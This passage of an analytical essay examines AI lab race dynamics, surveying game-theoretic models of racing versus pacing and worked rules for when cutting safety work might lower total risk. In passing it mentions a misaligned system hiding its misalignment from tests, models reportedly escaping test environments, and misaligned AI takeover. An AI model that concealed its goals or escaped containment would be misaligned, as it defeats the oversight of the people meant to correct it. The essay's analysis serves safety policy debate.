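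If two level firms both race, their profits grow at the rate α − β, compared with g(α − β) if both pace. Racing together therefore adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate, and both firms are better off pacing when the hazard is higher than this.

A firm may still race because it expects its rival to. A leader that slows down while its rival races gives up growth of (1 − g)α and avoids the danger only until the rival catches up, so it is willing to slow down only if the hazard is above (1 − g)α. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, this cutoff is 1 and the other is 0.5. The table uses a single hazard rate to represent the danger over a whole race.

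| Hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Only racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each firm expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not a race in which both firms always go at full speed |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs would fall to 0.25 and 0.5, because a firm that paced would give up less growth. Patience also makes pacing easier, because a patient firm cares more about the danger late in a race.

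A gap between the firms doesn't have to prevent pacing. The follower goes at full speed until it draws level. A leader that has just reached the limit of safety can slow to g and let the follower catch up, and a leader slightly past the limit can pause. A leader far past the limit keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

Pacing is harder to sustain if rivals see a model only when its developer releases it, some time after building it. A firm can then race in secret during that lag and gain a lasting lead before its rival responds. According to the formulas, pacing survives any lag if the hazard is above the upper cutoff and no lag if it is below the lower one. With a discount rate of 3, pacing survives a lag of up to 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, and up to 0.09 units at a hazard of 0.6.

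The lag can be long, as OpenAI's secrecy about o1 showed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators working inside labs, such as METR, could shorten it. The speed of safety research, g, is also fixed in the model. But labs do much of that research themselves, so a lab that moves staff and chips from safety to capabilities would lower g as well as raise its own speed.

### How much risk a month of delay must remove

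In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how strongly competition discourages a lab from waiting. The model covers a period of rapid progress that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to devote to capability research, and a disaster at any lab ruins them all.

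Delay usually lowers the risk in this model because safety knowledge grows in the meantime. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as how much one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate added up over the whole period). If V is 1%, a month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard by 0.01.

Suppose N labs are equally advanced and one considers waiting another month. Its system accounts for 1/N of the total hazard, so its delay removes V/N. It loses r, the monthly discount rate, because all its earnings arrive a month later.

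Waiting also makes the lab less likely to win commercial leadership, the prize in this race. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^k (e is about 2.718), where k measures how sensitive the contest is to a head start. A lab that starts with a 1/N chance therefore loses about k × (1/N) × (1 − 1/N) of that chance by waiting a month. If the prize makes up a share p of the industry's total value, this costs the lab a fraction k(N − 1)p/N of what it expects to earn.

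The lab accepts the delay if V/N is at least r + k(N − 1)p/N. Multiplying by N gives the hurdle that a month of delay must clear:

V = Nr + k(N − 1)p

With three labs, r at 0.25%, k at 7.5% and p at 50%, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that binds every lab at once, the hurdle falls to r, or 0.25%, because no lab falls behind by waiting and the labs together take the whole hazard into account. If a month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 5%, the three labs would gain from a rule that made them all wait, but none of them would wait alone.

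### The calibrated race

| Case | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, if speed did not affect who wins the prize | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that can add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The first row is an assumption. The 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half of their computing power on research and that the prize is half of the industry's value, then chooses k so that the model produces that amount of research. The 8.3% therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain the assumed speed, but nobody has measured how strong it actually is.

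The benefit of delay also depends on the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a 12-month pause. The common rule in the table is also extreme, cutting capability research from 50% of computing power to 0.06%, nearly a halt. The period lasts only 69 months because the labs' stock of chips keeps growing.

The case for slowing down is weaker but still holds when the risk is lower. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the hurdle for a racing lab is 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the chance to 3.8%. Competition for the prize accounts for an average of 44% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% in the main case. The rest arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger.

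The model also works less well when progress is very fast. If the period lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of k makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research. If k stays at 7.5%, they spend as much of it on research as they can.

### Required safety work and restraint by one lab

Suppose a regulator makes every lab raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by raising the share used for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if the labs also followed a common rule on capability research.

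Labs speed up because the extra safety work leaves less hazard for a delay to remove, so a month of delay at the old speed no longer reduces risk enough to justify it. In a related calculation, Gan assumes that safety research becomes a quarter more productive. If labs kept their speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, they raise research to 61% of computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. For larger improvements too, the faster race cancels between a quarter and a third of the reduction in risk. For the same reason, Gan does not expect the race to slow under the White House accord of September 2026, which sets up safety audits but no limit on speed.

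Restraint by one lab helps much less than a rule that binds all three. If one lab cuts its research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the same cut would achieve if it bound all three labs. If the lab cuts its research to 10%, the chance falls to 68%, compared with 52% under a common rule.

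A fall from 75% to 57% would still be a very large benefit if one company achieved it, but the company would have to give up nearly all its capability research. Rivals might also respond differently. Near the starting point, they ignore a small cut by one lab, and they would speed up if the prize were a smaller part of the industry's value.

### When every lab gets every finding

If every lab immediately publishes each capability finding and all labs build on the shared stock, no lab can get ahead, so the term k(N − 1)p disappears. A lab that does more research brings forward every lab's arrival, including its own, and raises the shared danger in the same proportion. It therefore weighs the whole danger against the time it saves. The hurdle falls to r, as it would under a common rule, and Gan finds that labs slow to the same pace as under that rule.

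Given this result, premise 1 counts against the argument for hurrying. If Lab B will get all of Lab A's algorithms immediately, Lab A can't gain a lead by finding them sooner, and hurrying also makes Lab B's system arrive earlier. A lab that believes its secrets leak immediately therefore has less reason to race than one that can keep them.

In practice, leaks take time, and the delay restores some of the reward for speed. Gan's formula gives a lab facing two evenly matched rivals a 33% chance of winning the prize with no head start, 35% with a one-month head start, 40% with four months and 51% with ten. DeepSeek took four months to follow o1's release, and OpenAI had kept the model secret for roughly ten months before releasing it.

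The result also fails if labs keep part of their research private, because they can compete on that part. It leaves out foreign rivals, who would receive the published findings without joining the arrangement. A one-way leak from Lab A to Lab B is worse for Lab A, since Lab B could combine Lab A's ideas with its own secrets and pull ahead. Even if two labs share every algorithm, the one with more chips can still expect to arrive first. Two labs that independently discover the same algorithm are still far from sharing all their research, because either may find the next one alone.

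### Racing at an expected loss

In *Racing to Ruin*, a greater danger ends the race sooner, as long as the danger stops when development does. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that it may make no difference. The model looks at the moment when a lab could release a very powerful system. The lab that releases first, the leader, pays an investment cost I. With probability q the system is safe and worth R to the leader, and otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each lab D. The follower gets none of the prize but suffers the same disaster. The expected payoffs are

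leader: qR − (1 − q)D − I

follower: −(1 − q)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a lab compares them. Leading is better than following whenever qR > I, however large D is. But the leader expects a gain only if qR > I + (1 − q)D. The paper calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where labs deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so.

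Suppose that q is 80%, I is 1, R is 10 and D is 100. Leading is worth −13 and following is worth −20, so each lab tries to lead. If D doubles, leading is worth −33 and following −40, so leading is still better by 7. Both labs would get zero if neither deployed, but the model does not include that option.

If a lab thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, D matters again, and a larger D makes the lab hurry more. If Lab A puts its own chance of safety at 80% and Lab B's at 70%, it gains a further 0.1 × 100, or 10, from leading. The paper calls this gain the saviour premium. It gives the labs that most fear a disaster the strongest reason to race, provided they trust themselves more than their rivals. Two labs can each believe that they are the safer one, but at least one of them must be wrong.

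The paper concludes that a limited accident would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise the labs' estimates of D. It recommends changing the payoffs instead. If the follower received half of the prize, leading would bring no advantage. A deposit that a lab forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate would also work, because only the leader could lose it. The deposit would have to be 2D to match the full social cost. No lab could pay that if D is the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some releases.

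*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that firms may race at an expected loss, but only if there are enough of them. The firms are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, each puts a larger share of its own into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

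Each firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. With more firms, each expects a loss but races anyway. According to the University of Chicago's account of the work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win.

The number of firms also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can still lower the risk, because the firms devote enough of them to safety. Above the critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk. A limit on chips could therefore make catastrophe more likely in an industry with only two or three labs.

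Gan also finds that more labs make the race riskier, although in that model each new lab adds its own chips instead of taking a share of a fixed total. The hurdle is 5.0% a month with two labs, 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. A race between two labs takes about 28 months and has a 53% chance of catastrophe, while a race among four takes about 15 months and has an 81% chance.

### What the models predict about a close rival

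| Model | If one lab slows down | If the danger grows |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | A close rival may overtake it | Labs take more care |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its rival stops too, if it sees the stop and the danger is high enough | The race ends sooner |
| *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | Its rival paces or races, depending on the hazard and on expectations | Pacing becomes easier |
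| Gan | Its rivals slow a little or not at all | Labs slow down, if the contest for the prize is unchanged |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Its rival deploys first | Nothing changes, or labs hurry more |

The models differ on whether danger restrains labs mainly because their assumptions about the rival differ. In the suicide region, a lab that holds back can't prevent the disaster, because its rival deploys anyway. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* defends this assumption on the grounds that its model describes a race already under way. It contrasts that model with an earlier RAND one, in which labs choose before the race starts and a large enough danger can make restraint stable. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model are also in the middle of a race, and they stop. Whether the race has started therefore matters less than whether a rival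 would notice restraint and respond to it.

Monitoring has different effects for the same reason. In the suicide-region model, monitoring eases the race while neither lab can deploy, but when one gets close, the other may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. Fudenberg and Koh find that with perfect monitoring and rational rivals, firms don't rush past the stopping point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. A firm in their model also loses less by stopping, since it keeps earning from what it has built, whereas the follower in the suicide region gets none of the prize. It therefore matters how much the loser keeps. If a lab a few months behind can still sell its models, as labs in that position do today, the assumption that the winner takes everything is too strong.

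The models also differ on how a close rival affects the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close rival is dangerous because a small cut in safety can decide who wins. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms can likewise gain more by pressing on against a level rival than against one far behind, so a close race may go further, but it still stops at the limit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two level firms can pace together indefinitely, and a leader may even slow down to let its rival draw level. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues emphasise the number of rivals and expect competitors to slow down if one firm can credibly commit to more safety. Gan is less hopeful, because rivals in that model are also tempted by the prize that the cautious lab gives up.

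All these models count only the labs' own losses. A lab that also cared about harm to everyone else would accept a longer delay, and rivals who knew this would have more reason to expect restraint.

Nobody knows the real hazard, and labs can hide their models for months, so frontier labs could well be in the range where racing and pacing are both stable. In that range, Lab A's beliefs about how Lab B would respond matter as much as its estimate of the gap. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support soon after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. Lab A has a reason to slow down if it believes statements like these, even if Lab B is only a month behind. But if it expects Lab B to race regardless, it will race too, which gives Lab B the same reason to keep racing.

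## When cutting safety work would lower the total risk

Cutting safety work makes Lab A's own system more dangerous. Even if Lab A is right that Lab B will race whatever happens, hurrying lowers the total risk only if it prevents enough harm from Lab B to outweigh that added danger, which is what premises 3, 4 and 5 together imply.

### A rule for Lab A

The following rule is a simple illustration with invented numbers. Let W be the chance that Lab A arrives first, a the chance of disaster if it does, and b the chance of disaster if Lab B arrives first. The total risk is

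Wa + (1 − W)b

If Lab A cuts its safety time, both W and a rise. The total risk falls only if

(rise in W) × (b − new a) > (old W) × (rise in a)

The left side is the gain when cutting safety work lets Lab A beat a more dangerous rival. The right side is the loss when Lab A would have come first anyway but now does so with a less safe system.

Suppose that cutting six months of safety work raises W from 0.5 to 0.7 and a from 10% to 16%.

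| Case | Total risk if Lab A does all its safety work | Total risk if it hurries |
|---|---|---|
| b is 30% | 20% | 20.2% |
| b is 40% | 25% | 23.2% |
| b is 40%, but Lab B also hurries, so W returns to 0.5 and b rises to 46% | 25% | 31% |

With these numbers, hurrying lowers the total risk only if b is above 31%. Lab B's system would have to be about twice as dangerous as Lab A's rushed one, and three times as dangerous as the one Lab A would have built with its full safety time. Lab A must also expect Lab B not to cut its own safety work in response. In the last row, premise 5 is false, and both labs end up with riskier systems and the same chances of winning as before.

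The result also depends on how likely Lab A is to come first before it hurries. If that chance is already 90% and b is 40%, the total risk is 13%. Hurrying would raise the total to at least 16%, because Lab A's chance of coming first can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If the chance is only 10% and hurrying raises it to 30%, the total risk falls from 37% to 32.8%. A lab that is far behind is unlikely to get to use its careful system, so being less careful adds little to the total risk. The argument for hurrying is therefore more tempting for labs that are behind than for a clear leader.

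### Whether Lab B found the algorithm or copied it

Lab A gains a month of lead for each month it saves only if Lab B works independently. If Lab B depends on copying Lab A's results, Lab B's date moves earlier too. In the extreme case, Lab A gains no lead. With W still at 0.5 and b at 40%, hurrying then raises the total risk from 25% to 28%.

Most rivals will be somewhere in between. Let f be the share of Lab A's saved time that Lab B also saves, so that Lab A gains 1 − f months of lead for each month it cuts. If W rises in proportion to the extra lead, and b is 40%, the results are:

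| f | W after hurrying | Total risk (25% without hurrying) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | 24.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 25.6% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 28% |

Hurrying stops helping when f reaches 0.375.

f depends on what Lab B still needs from Lab A more than on how it got the algorithm. If Lab B stole the algorithm last month and has its own chips and engineers, it can already train its model, and Lab A's schedule no longer affects it, so f is low. But f may be high if Lab B discovered the algorithm by itself and plans to distil Lab A's next release. A past theft matters mainly as evidence that Lab B will be able to steal again.

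Several authors think that f is high between the United States and China. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan by Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, describes a case in which China advances mainly through leaked models and algorithms. An early slowdown would then be "basically free" for American companies, which could move at the speed China would manage alone.

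Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some technologies leak slowly. Countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips, because those leads rest on factories and tacit manufacturing skill. AI knowledge spreads more easily, but f is probably well below 1 for the strongest Chinese labs, which have published methods of their own. Nobody has measured f for any pair of labs.

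Better security lowers f, which makes hurrying more effective but also makes a lead last longer even if the lab doesn't hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in the security chapter of Situational Awareness, worries most about a rival stealing a model that can do AI research. Even a rival that had been far behind could immediately use the stolen model to build better ones, and it would probably skip safety precautions. If Lab A saves time by postponing its security work, it may raise f, b and a together.

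### What a month of safety work achieves

In the example, six months of safety work lower *a* by six percentage points, or one point a month. No lab has measured the real rate. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes that the rate changes greatly over time. His model covers AI at least as capable as people and divides safety work into stages by whether such a system exists yet.

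| Stage | Length | Progress in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Before the system exists | Varies | Moderate |
| Just after it exists | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| Next | Several years | Moderate |
| Last | No end | Very slow |

Before the system exists, researchers can study only weaker ones, and they don't know which design will matter. Once it exists, they can run it under restrictions, look for its faults and use it to help with the research. Progress slows again after they have solved the easiest problems. *Slowing AI* gives further reasons why months late in development may be worth more, one being that governments and labs would take the danger more seriously by then. Much of this depends on people realising how late it is.

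If safety work achieves most at the start, Lab A should drop its last months of work first. How many it should drop depends on h, the chance that Lab B arrives during the next month. Another month of work lowers the total risk if

(fall in a) × (1 − h) > h × (b − a)

The earlier example, in which six months of delay lower W from 0.7 to 0.5, implies that h is about 5.5%. Suppose that b is 40% and that safety improves along the curve described earlier, with a 22% chance of disaster after six months of work and 5% after twelve. After six months, another month lowers a by 4.9 points, far more than the 1.0 point the rule requires. After ten months, another month lowers it by 1.82 points, just short of the required 1.85, so Lab A should stop at about month ten. In this example, a close and much more dangerous rival justifies cutting safety work from twelve months to ten, but cutting it to six would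 increase the total risk.

Kokotajlo doubts that researchers can achieve so much in a few months. A capable, misaligned system might realise that it is misaligned and hide this until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't rely on tests to find the remaining problems. They may also have to restart training several times with different designs. Kokotajlo thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers without help from AI probably couldn't finish it even in a decade. Nate Soares, who is even more pessimistic, expects people who work with AI on the problem to settle on wrong answers, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026).

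If they are right, Lab A loses less by cutting six months, but it also has less to gain from winning. If a rises from 90% to 92%, b is 95%, and W again rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the total risk rises from 92.5% to 92.9%. With odds like these, it hardly matters which lab arrives first, and anything that delays both would help far more.

Lab A may be unable to tell how much risk it has added. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe passes a safety test 90% of the time, and a system with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time. If Lab A thinks it is equally likely to have either system, passing a test should raise its confidence that it has the safer one from 50% to only 53%. Hurrying raised a from 10% to 16% in the example, and a lab with tests like Bostrom's would have trouble detecting that change. These tests are an assumption, though, and real ones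 may be more informative.

Bostrom concludes from the tests that a lab should adjust its release date as results come in, rather than fix it in advance. It should release sooner if its system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. A lab that sets its date by watching a rival loses much of the benefit of adjusting, because bad results can no longer change its plans.

### Whether Lab A is the safer lab

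Labs have some evidence on whether b is well above a, as premise 4 requires. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites tests by a US government centre in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested.

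These figures show a real difference in protection against misuse, at least for that model. They don't show that a Chinese lab's next system is twelve times as likely to cause a disaster, or even twice as likely. A model that refuses every malicious request may still be misaligned, and a lab can test thoroughly without publishing the results. Anthropic also competes with the companies it criticises. The comparison doesn't help a San Francisco lab decide whether it is safer than another lab in the same city, which is often the rival closest behind it.

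Overconfidence can lead each lab to make a choice that seems sensible but leaves both worse off. Suppose two labs are equally careful, and each would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it did all its safety work. Each wrongly believes that the other's chance is 40%, and so calculates that hurrying would lower the total risk from 25% to 23.2%. Both hurry, neither gains a lead, and the true risk rises from 10% to 16%.

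A lab can allow for this kind of error by averaging b over the values it considers possible, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. If Lab A thinks there is a 50% chance that b is 40% and a 50% chance that Lab B is as careful as itself, with b at 10%, the average is 25%, which is below the 31% at which hurrying starts to help. For hurrying to help, Lab A would have to be more than 70% sure that b is 40%.

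A lab's staff are badly placed to make that judgement, since their pay, status and colleagues' opinions all favour the view that their lab should win. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, asks what could guide people to act well even when they are biased, misinformed or subtly influenced by those around them. Saunders thinks that choosing whatever they believe will have the best consequences is not enough. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* similarly warns about the claim that rivals would fail to use safety methods a careful lab gave them. The claim is plausible, but it is also convenient for a lab that wants to stay ahead.

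Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares reject the comparison between labs. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead* argues that AI engineers don't understand their systems well enough for good intentions to make a difference: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." If that's right, b and a in the rule are nearly equal, and hurrying can't help if b is no higher than the new a.

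Premises 1 and 4 are in tension, even for a reader who doesn't share their pessimism. If two labs train similar models with the same algorithm, their systems are likely to share some faults. The more evidence Lab A has that Lab B's algorithms resemble its own, the less reason it has to assume that b is much higher than a. Lab B might still be more dangerous because it tests less or guards its weights badly, but Lab A needs separate evidence for that.

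### Misuse of power and the cost of waiting

The rule so far counts only accidents, and many people who want the United States to lead in AI care at least as much about what the winner would do with a working system. Anthropic argues that authoritarian rule has always depended on people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that powerful AI could remove this limit. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, another chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner compares the possible military advantage from a lead of one to three years with the US coalition's advantage over Iraq in the Gulf War.

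Lab A can add this danger to a and b. Suppose b is 30%, there is a 50% chance that somebody uses Lab B's system to seize or entrench power if it works, and this would be 40% as bad as a disaster. That adds 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 14 percentage points, to b. If the chance of such misuse is 10% for Lab A, the same calculation adds about 3.5 points to a. Hurrying then lowers total expected harm from 28.8% to 26.8%, although it slightly raised the risk when only accidents counted.

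This result depends on the labs having different chances of misuse. If both have a 10% chance, hurrying slightly raises the total risk again, from 23.2% to 23.4%. Fear of an authoritarian government can therefore be a reason to hurry against a lab which that government controls, but not a reason for two companies in the same country to race each other. Kokotajlo also counts concentration of power as a danger, whichever company wins. If one to three companies did most of the world's work with AI and chose its values in private, their leaders could have more power than any government. A larger lead for Lab A makes that outcome more likely.

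Delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also has risks. About 170,000 people die every day, and such a system might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. If people alive today could expect 40 more years without it and 1,400 years with it, launching it immediately would raise their life expectancy even if it had a 97% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom leaves out future generations here, and people who count them would accept much less risk.

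The 97% figure applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. Far fewer people would die because of a delay of a few months. Even if the system would end nearly all deaths at once, a six-month delay would lead to about 31 million deaths at 170,000 a day, or 0.4% of the world's population. Raising extinction risk by 0.4 percentage points would cause the same expected number of deaths. Avoiding the deaths from delay could matter in a close case like the first row of the first table, where hurrying raised the total risk by 0.2 points, but it can't justify the three-point rise that results when Lab B copies everything.

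*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be right for humanity as a whole. Selfish lab leaders may therefore use better safety methods to justify an earlier release, so spreading those methods would not always reduce the risk.

### When the second system is dangerous too

The rule also assumes that the danger ends when the first system arrives safely. But Lab B doesn't disappear if it loses. Let r be the share of the second system's danger that remains after the first has arrived without a disaster. The total risk becomes

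W[a + (1 − a)rb] + (1 − W)[b + (1 − b)ra]

The table uses the example in which b is 40% and hurrying helped.

| r | Total risk with full safety work | Total risk if Lab A hurries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 23.2% |
| 0.25 | 30.3% | 29.8% |
| 0.5 | 35.5% | 36.4% |
| 1 | 46% | 49.6% |

Hurrying stops lowering the total risk when a third of the second system's danger remains. If all of it remains, it makes no difference which system arrives first, and hurrying only makes Lab A's own system more dangerous.

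To lower r, Lab A has to do something with its lead. Greenblatt and Larsen's plan includes four ways a lab with a well-aligned system might stop others from building a dangerous one. The lab could give rivals a working safety method, stay permanently ahead of them, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them. Each has problems. A rival that is racing hard will refuse a safety method that slows it down a lot, and a lab that uses such a method itself may lose its lead. Sabotage could involve hacking other labs or even taking over the world, which is the kind of misuse that hurrying was supposed to prevent.

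*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* adds defence to the list, which is work that makes the world harder for a dangerous AI to harm. Lab A could start some of this work before its new system is ready. If it cuts that work to arrive sooner, both r and a rise.

### Hurrying early in order to wait later

The best argument for speed is that a lab should move fast while its systems are too weak to cause a catastrophe, then use the lead it has gained to work on safety when that work achieves the most. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one or two months leaves "no room at all to get safety right". Bostrom calls his version of this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to reach the dangerous system sooner than planned and then pause for some months or a few years before using it fully.

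*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives similar advice to an imaginary developer. Until AI makes AI research roughly three times as fast, the developer should expand its capabilities aggressively and use most of its safety resources to prepare for what comes later. This supports postponing some safety work, and perhaps skipping work on models that will soon be obsolete, but not cutting safety time on the dangerous system itself.

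Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much of the early gain survives. Suppose a late month of safety work is worth k early months, and p is the chance that the lab really will spend its lead on safety. Giving up early months for late ones helps if

p × (1 − f) × k > 1

If one late month of safety work is worth three early ones and Lab B saves half as much time as Lab A, the exchange lowers the total risk only if p, the probability that Lab A keeps its promise, is above two-thirds. At the same three-to-one value, if Lab B saves at least two-thirds as much time as Lab A, the exchange can't lower the risk even if Lab A is certain to keep its promise.

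Aschenbrenner himself proposes lowering f through tighter security. If security slows a lab's research by 10%, the country keeps 90% of its speed and all of its discoveries. A faster lab whose rivals steal everything has no algorithmic lead. Aschenbrenner admits that a lab that does this alone may lose ground to domestic competitors, so every lab would have to accept the delay.

Greenblatt and Larsen describe in more detail how a careful company should spend a lead of 1 to 12 months. It should keep increasing its systems' capabilities, under close supervision, until they could take over AI research and the safety work that goes with it. Then it should stop and use most of its lead to make those systems trustworthy and good at safety research. It should save some of the lead, because the systems will also need time to make their successors safe. After that, it should let the systems manage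 further development, since people would be too slow to keep up.

Stopping later gives the company stronger AI to help with the safety work, but it may lose control before it stops. A company with an unusually large lead can pause sooner. If supervision might fail before the planned stopping point, the company could pause earlier, but Greenblatt and Larsen think the total risk is probably lowest if it accepts some chance of losing control at that stage, because it then has more time to make the handover safe.

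Greenblatt and Larsen say that misaligned AI taking over is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, and they recommend it only for a world without better options. The preferred plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Larsen and Kokotajlo helped write, is to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), that plan depends on slower research, more openness from labs and a wider spread of power among companies and countries.

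### Why a lead may bring no extra safety

The argument for hurrying early requires a lab that has been racing for years to stop when continuing is most tempting. Greenblatt and Larsen expect that in practice companies will push past the point where they should pause. Amodei, who thinks some acceleration is necessary, conceded in the interview with ChinaTalk that the more a country accelerates to stay ahead, the less time it has to be careful. Competition also makes a lead look too small to use for safety work, so a lab that is six months ahead can decide to wait until it is nine months ahead.

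A lab can also use up its lead too early. Bostrom warns that if a pause comes before it is useful, people may conclude that it was pointless and be less willing to pause again. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, capabilities may jump when it ends, and developers will have had less experience with systems of intermediate strength.

Arbel and Tokson doubt that a lead is worth this much risk. They argue that a country could make its advantage permanent only by using it to disable its rival, through conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation. A rival that saw this coming might attack first, possibly with nuclear weapons. Each side's efforts to get ahead also look aggressive to the other, which speeds up in response. Hurrying therefore raises b and adds a risk of war that the rule leaves out.

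If self-improving AI did make a lead of a few months decisive, their argument would be weaker, but a fault that Lab A missed in its hurry would also be less likely to be found in time.

The most radical alternative in Greenblatt and Larsen's plan is for the leading company to stop advancing and let a rival overtake it. The company could then put all its staff and chips into safety research and give the results to whichever lab is ahead. Giving up first place would also be a big enough sacrifice to convince governments and competitors that the company's warnings were sincere. Greenblatt and Larsen think chief executives are very unlikely to agree, but find it quite plausible that people will later see it as the obviously right choice.

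If Lab A did this in the example where b is 40%, W would fall to zero and the total risk would equal b. To lower the total risk, Lab A's research would have to cut Lab B's risk from 40% to below 25%, which is the total risk when Lab A stays in the race and does all its safety work.

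## What a lab can do other than cut its safety work

Besides rushing its own system or stepping aside for Lab B, Lab A can protect its lead, do more safety work in the same number of months, find out how close Lab B really is, or try to change what Lab B does. The best choice depends on the rival.

| Response | Rival it suits best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better security | One that copies | Slower research |
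| More staff and chips for safety | Any close rival | Slower capability research |
| Checking on the rival | One that Lab A knows little about | Lab A may have to open up too |
| A conditional promise | One that would slow down if others did | Little, unless the rival cheats |
| Joining the rival | One that is ahead and careful | Independence, and perhaps most of the profit |
| A common rule | Any rival that the rule binds | Part of the lead over everyone else |

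### Protecting the lead

Suppose a new algorithm puts Lab A 4.6 months further ahead of Lab B, and stronger security would slow Lab A's research by 10% for a year, a delay of 1.2 months. The security is worth having if it makes Lab B at least 26 percentage points less likely to get the algorithm. It can't do that if Lab B is about to discover the algorithm anyway. But if Lab B mostly copies, security keeps Lab A ahead without making its own system any more dangerous.

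Anthropic recently postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei's explanation that the company wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the alignment of the model.

### More safety work in the same months

A lab can also respond to a nearer deadline by putting more people and chips on safety at once. Suppose safety takes up a tenth of Lab A's staff and computing power, and Lab A doubles that share. If Tadepalli's formula for the speed of software research also holds for safety research, which nobody has shown, twelve months of safety work would take six. Capability research would keep eight-ninths of its resources, so it would lose about three weeks of progress over those six months. If Lab A doubled only the safety staff, the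 work would take about eight months, because people would have to wait for chips.

The trade looks this good because the safety team in the example starts small. In practice, new staff need training, and some tests take the same time however many people run them. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams after its models escaped from test environments run with outside partners. It also paused non-essential training. Product engineers can tighten network controls and build monitoring tools, but most of them probably can't do alignment research. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety when it halted frontier training in the summer.

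### Checking on the rival

OpenAI could have avoided a mistake in September 2026 by contacting Buckmaster and Alpöge before it assigned 10,000 agents to the Navier–Stokes problem. But a rival may refuse to answer or lie, so labs need a source of information that both sides trust.

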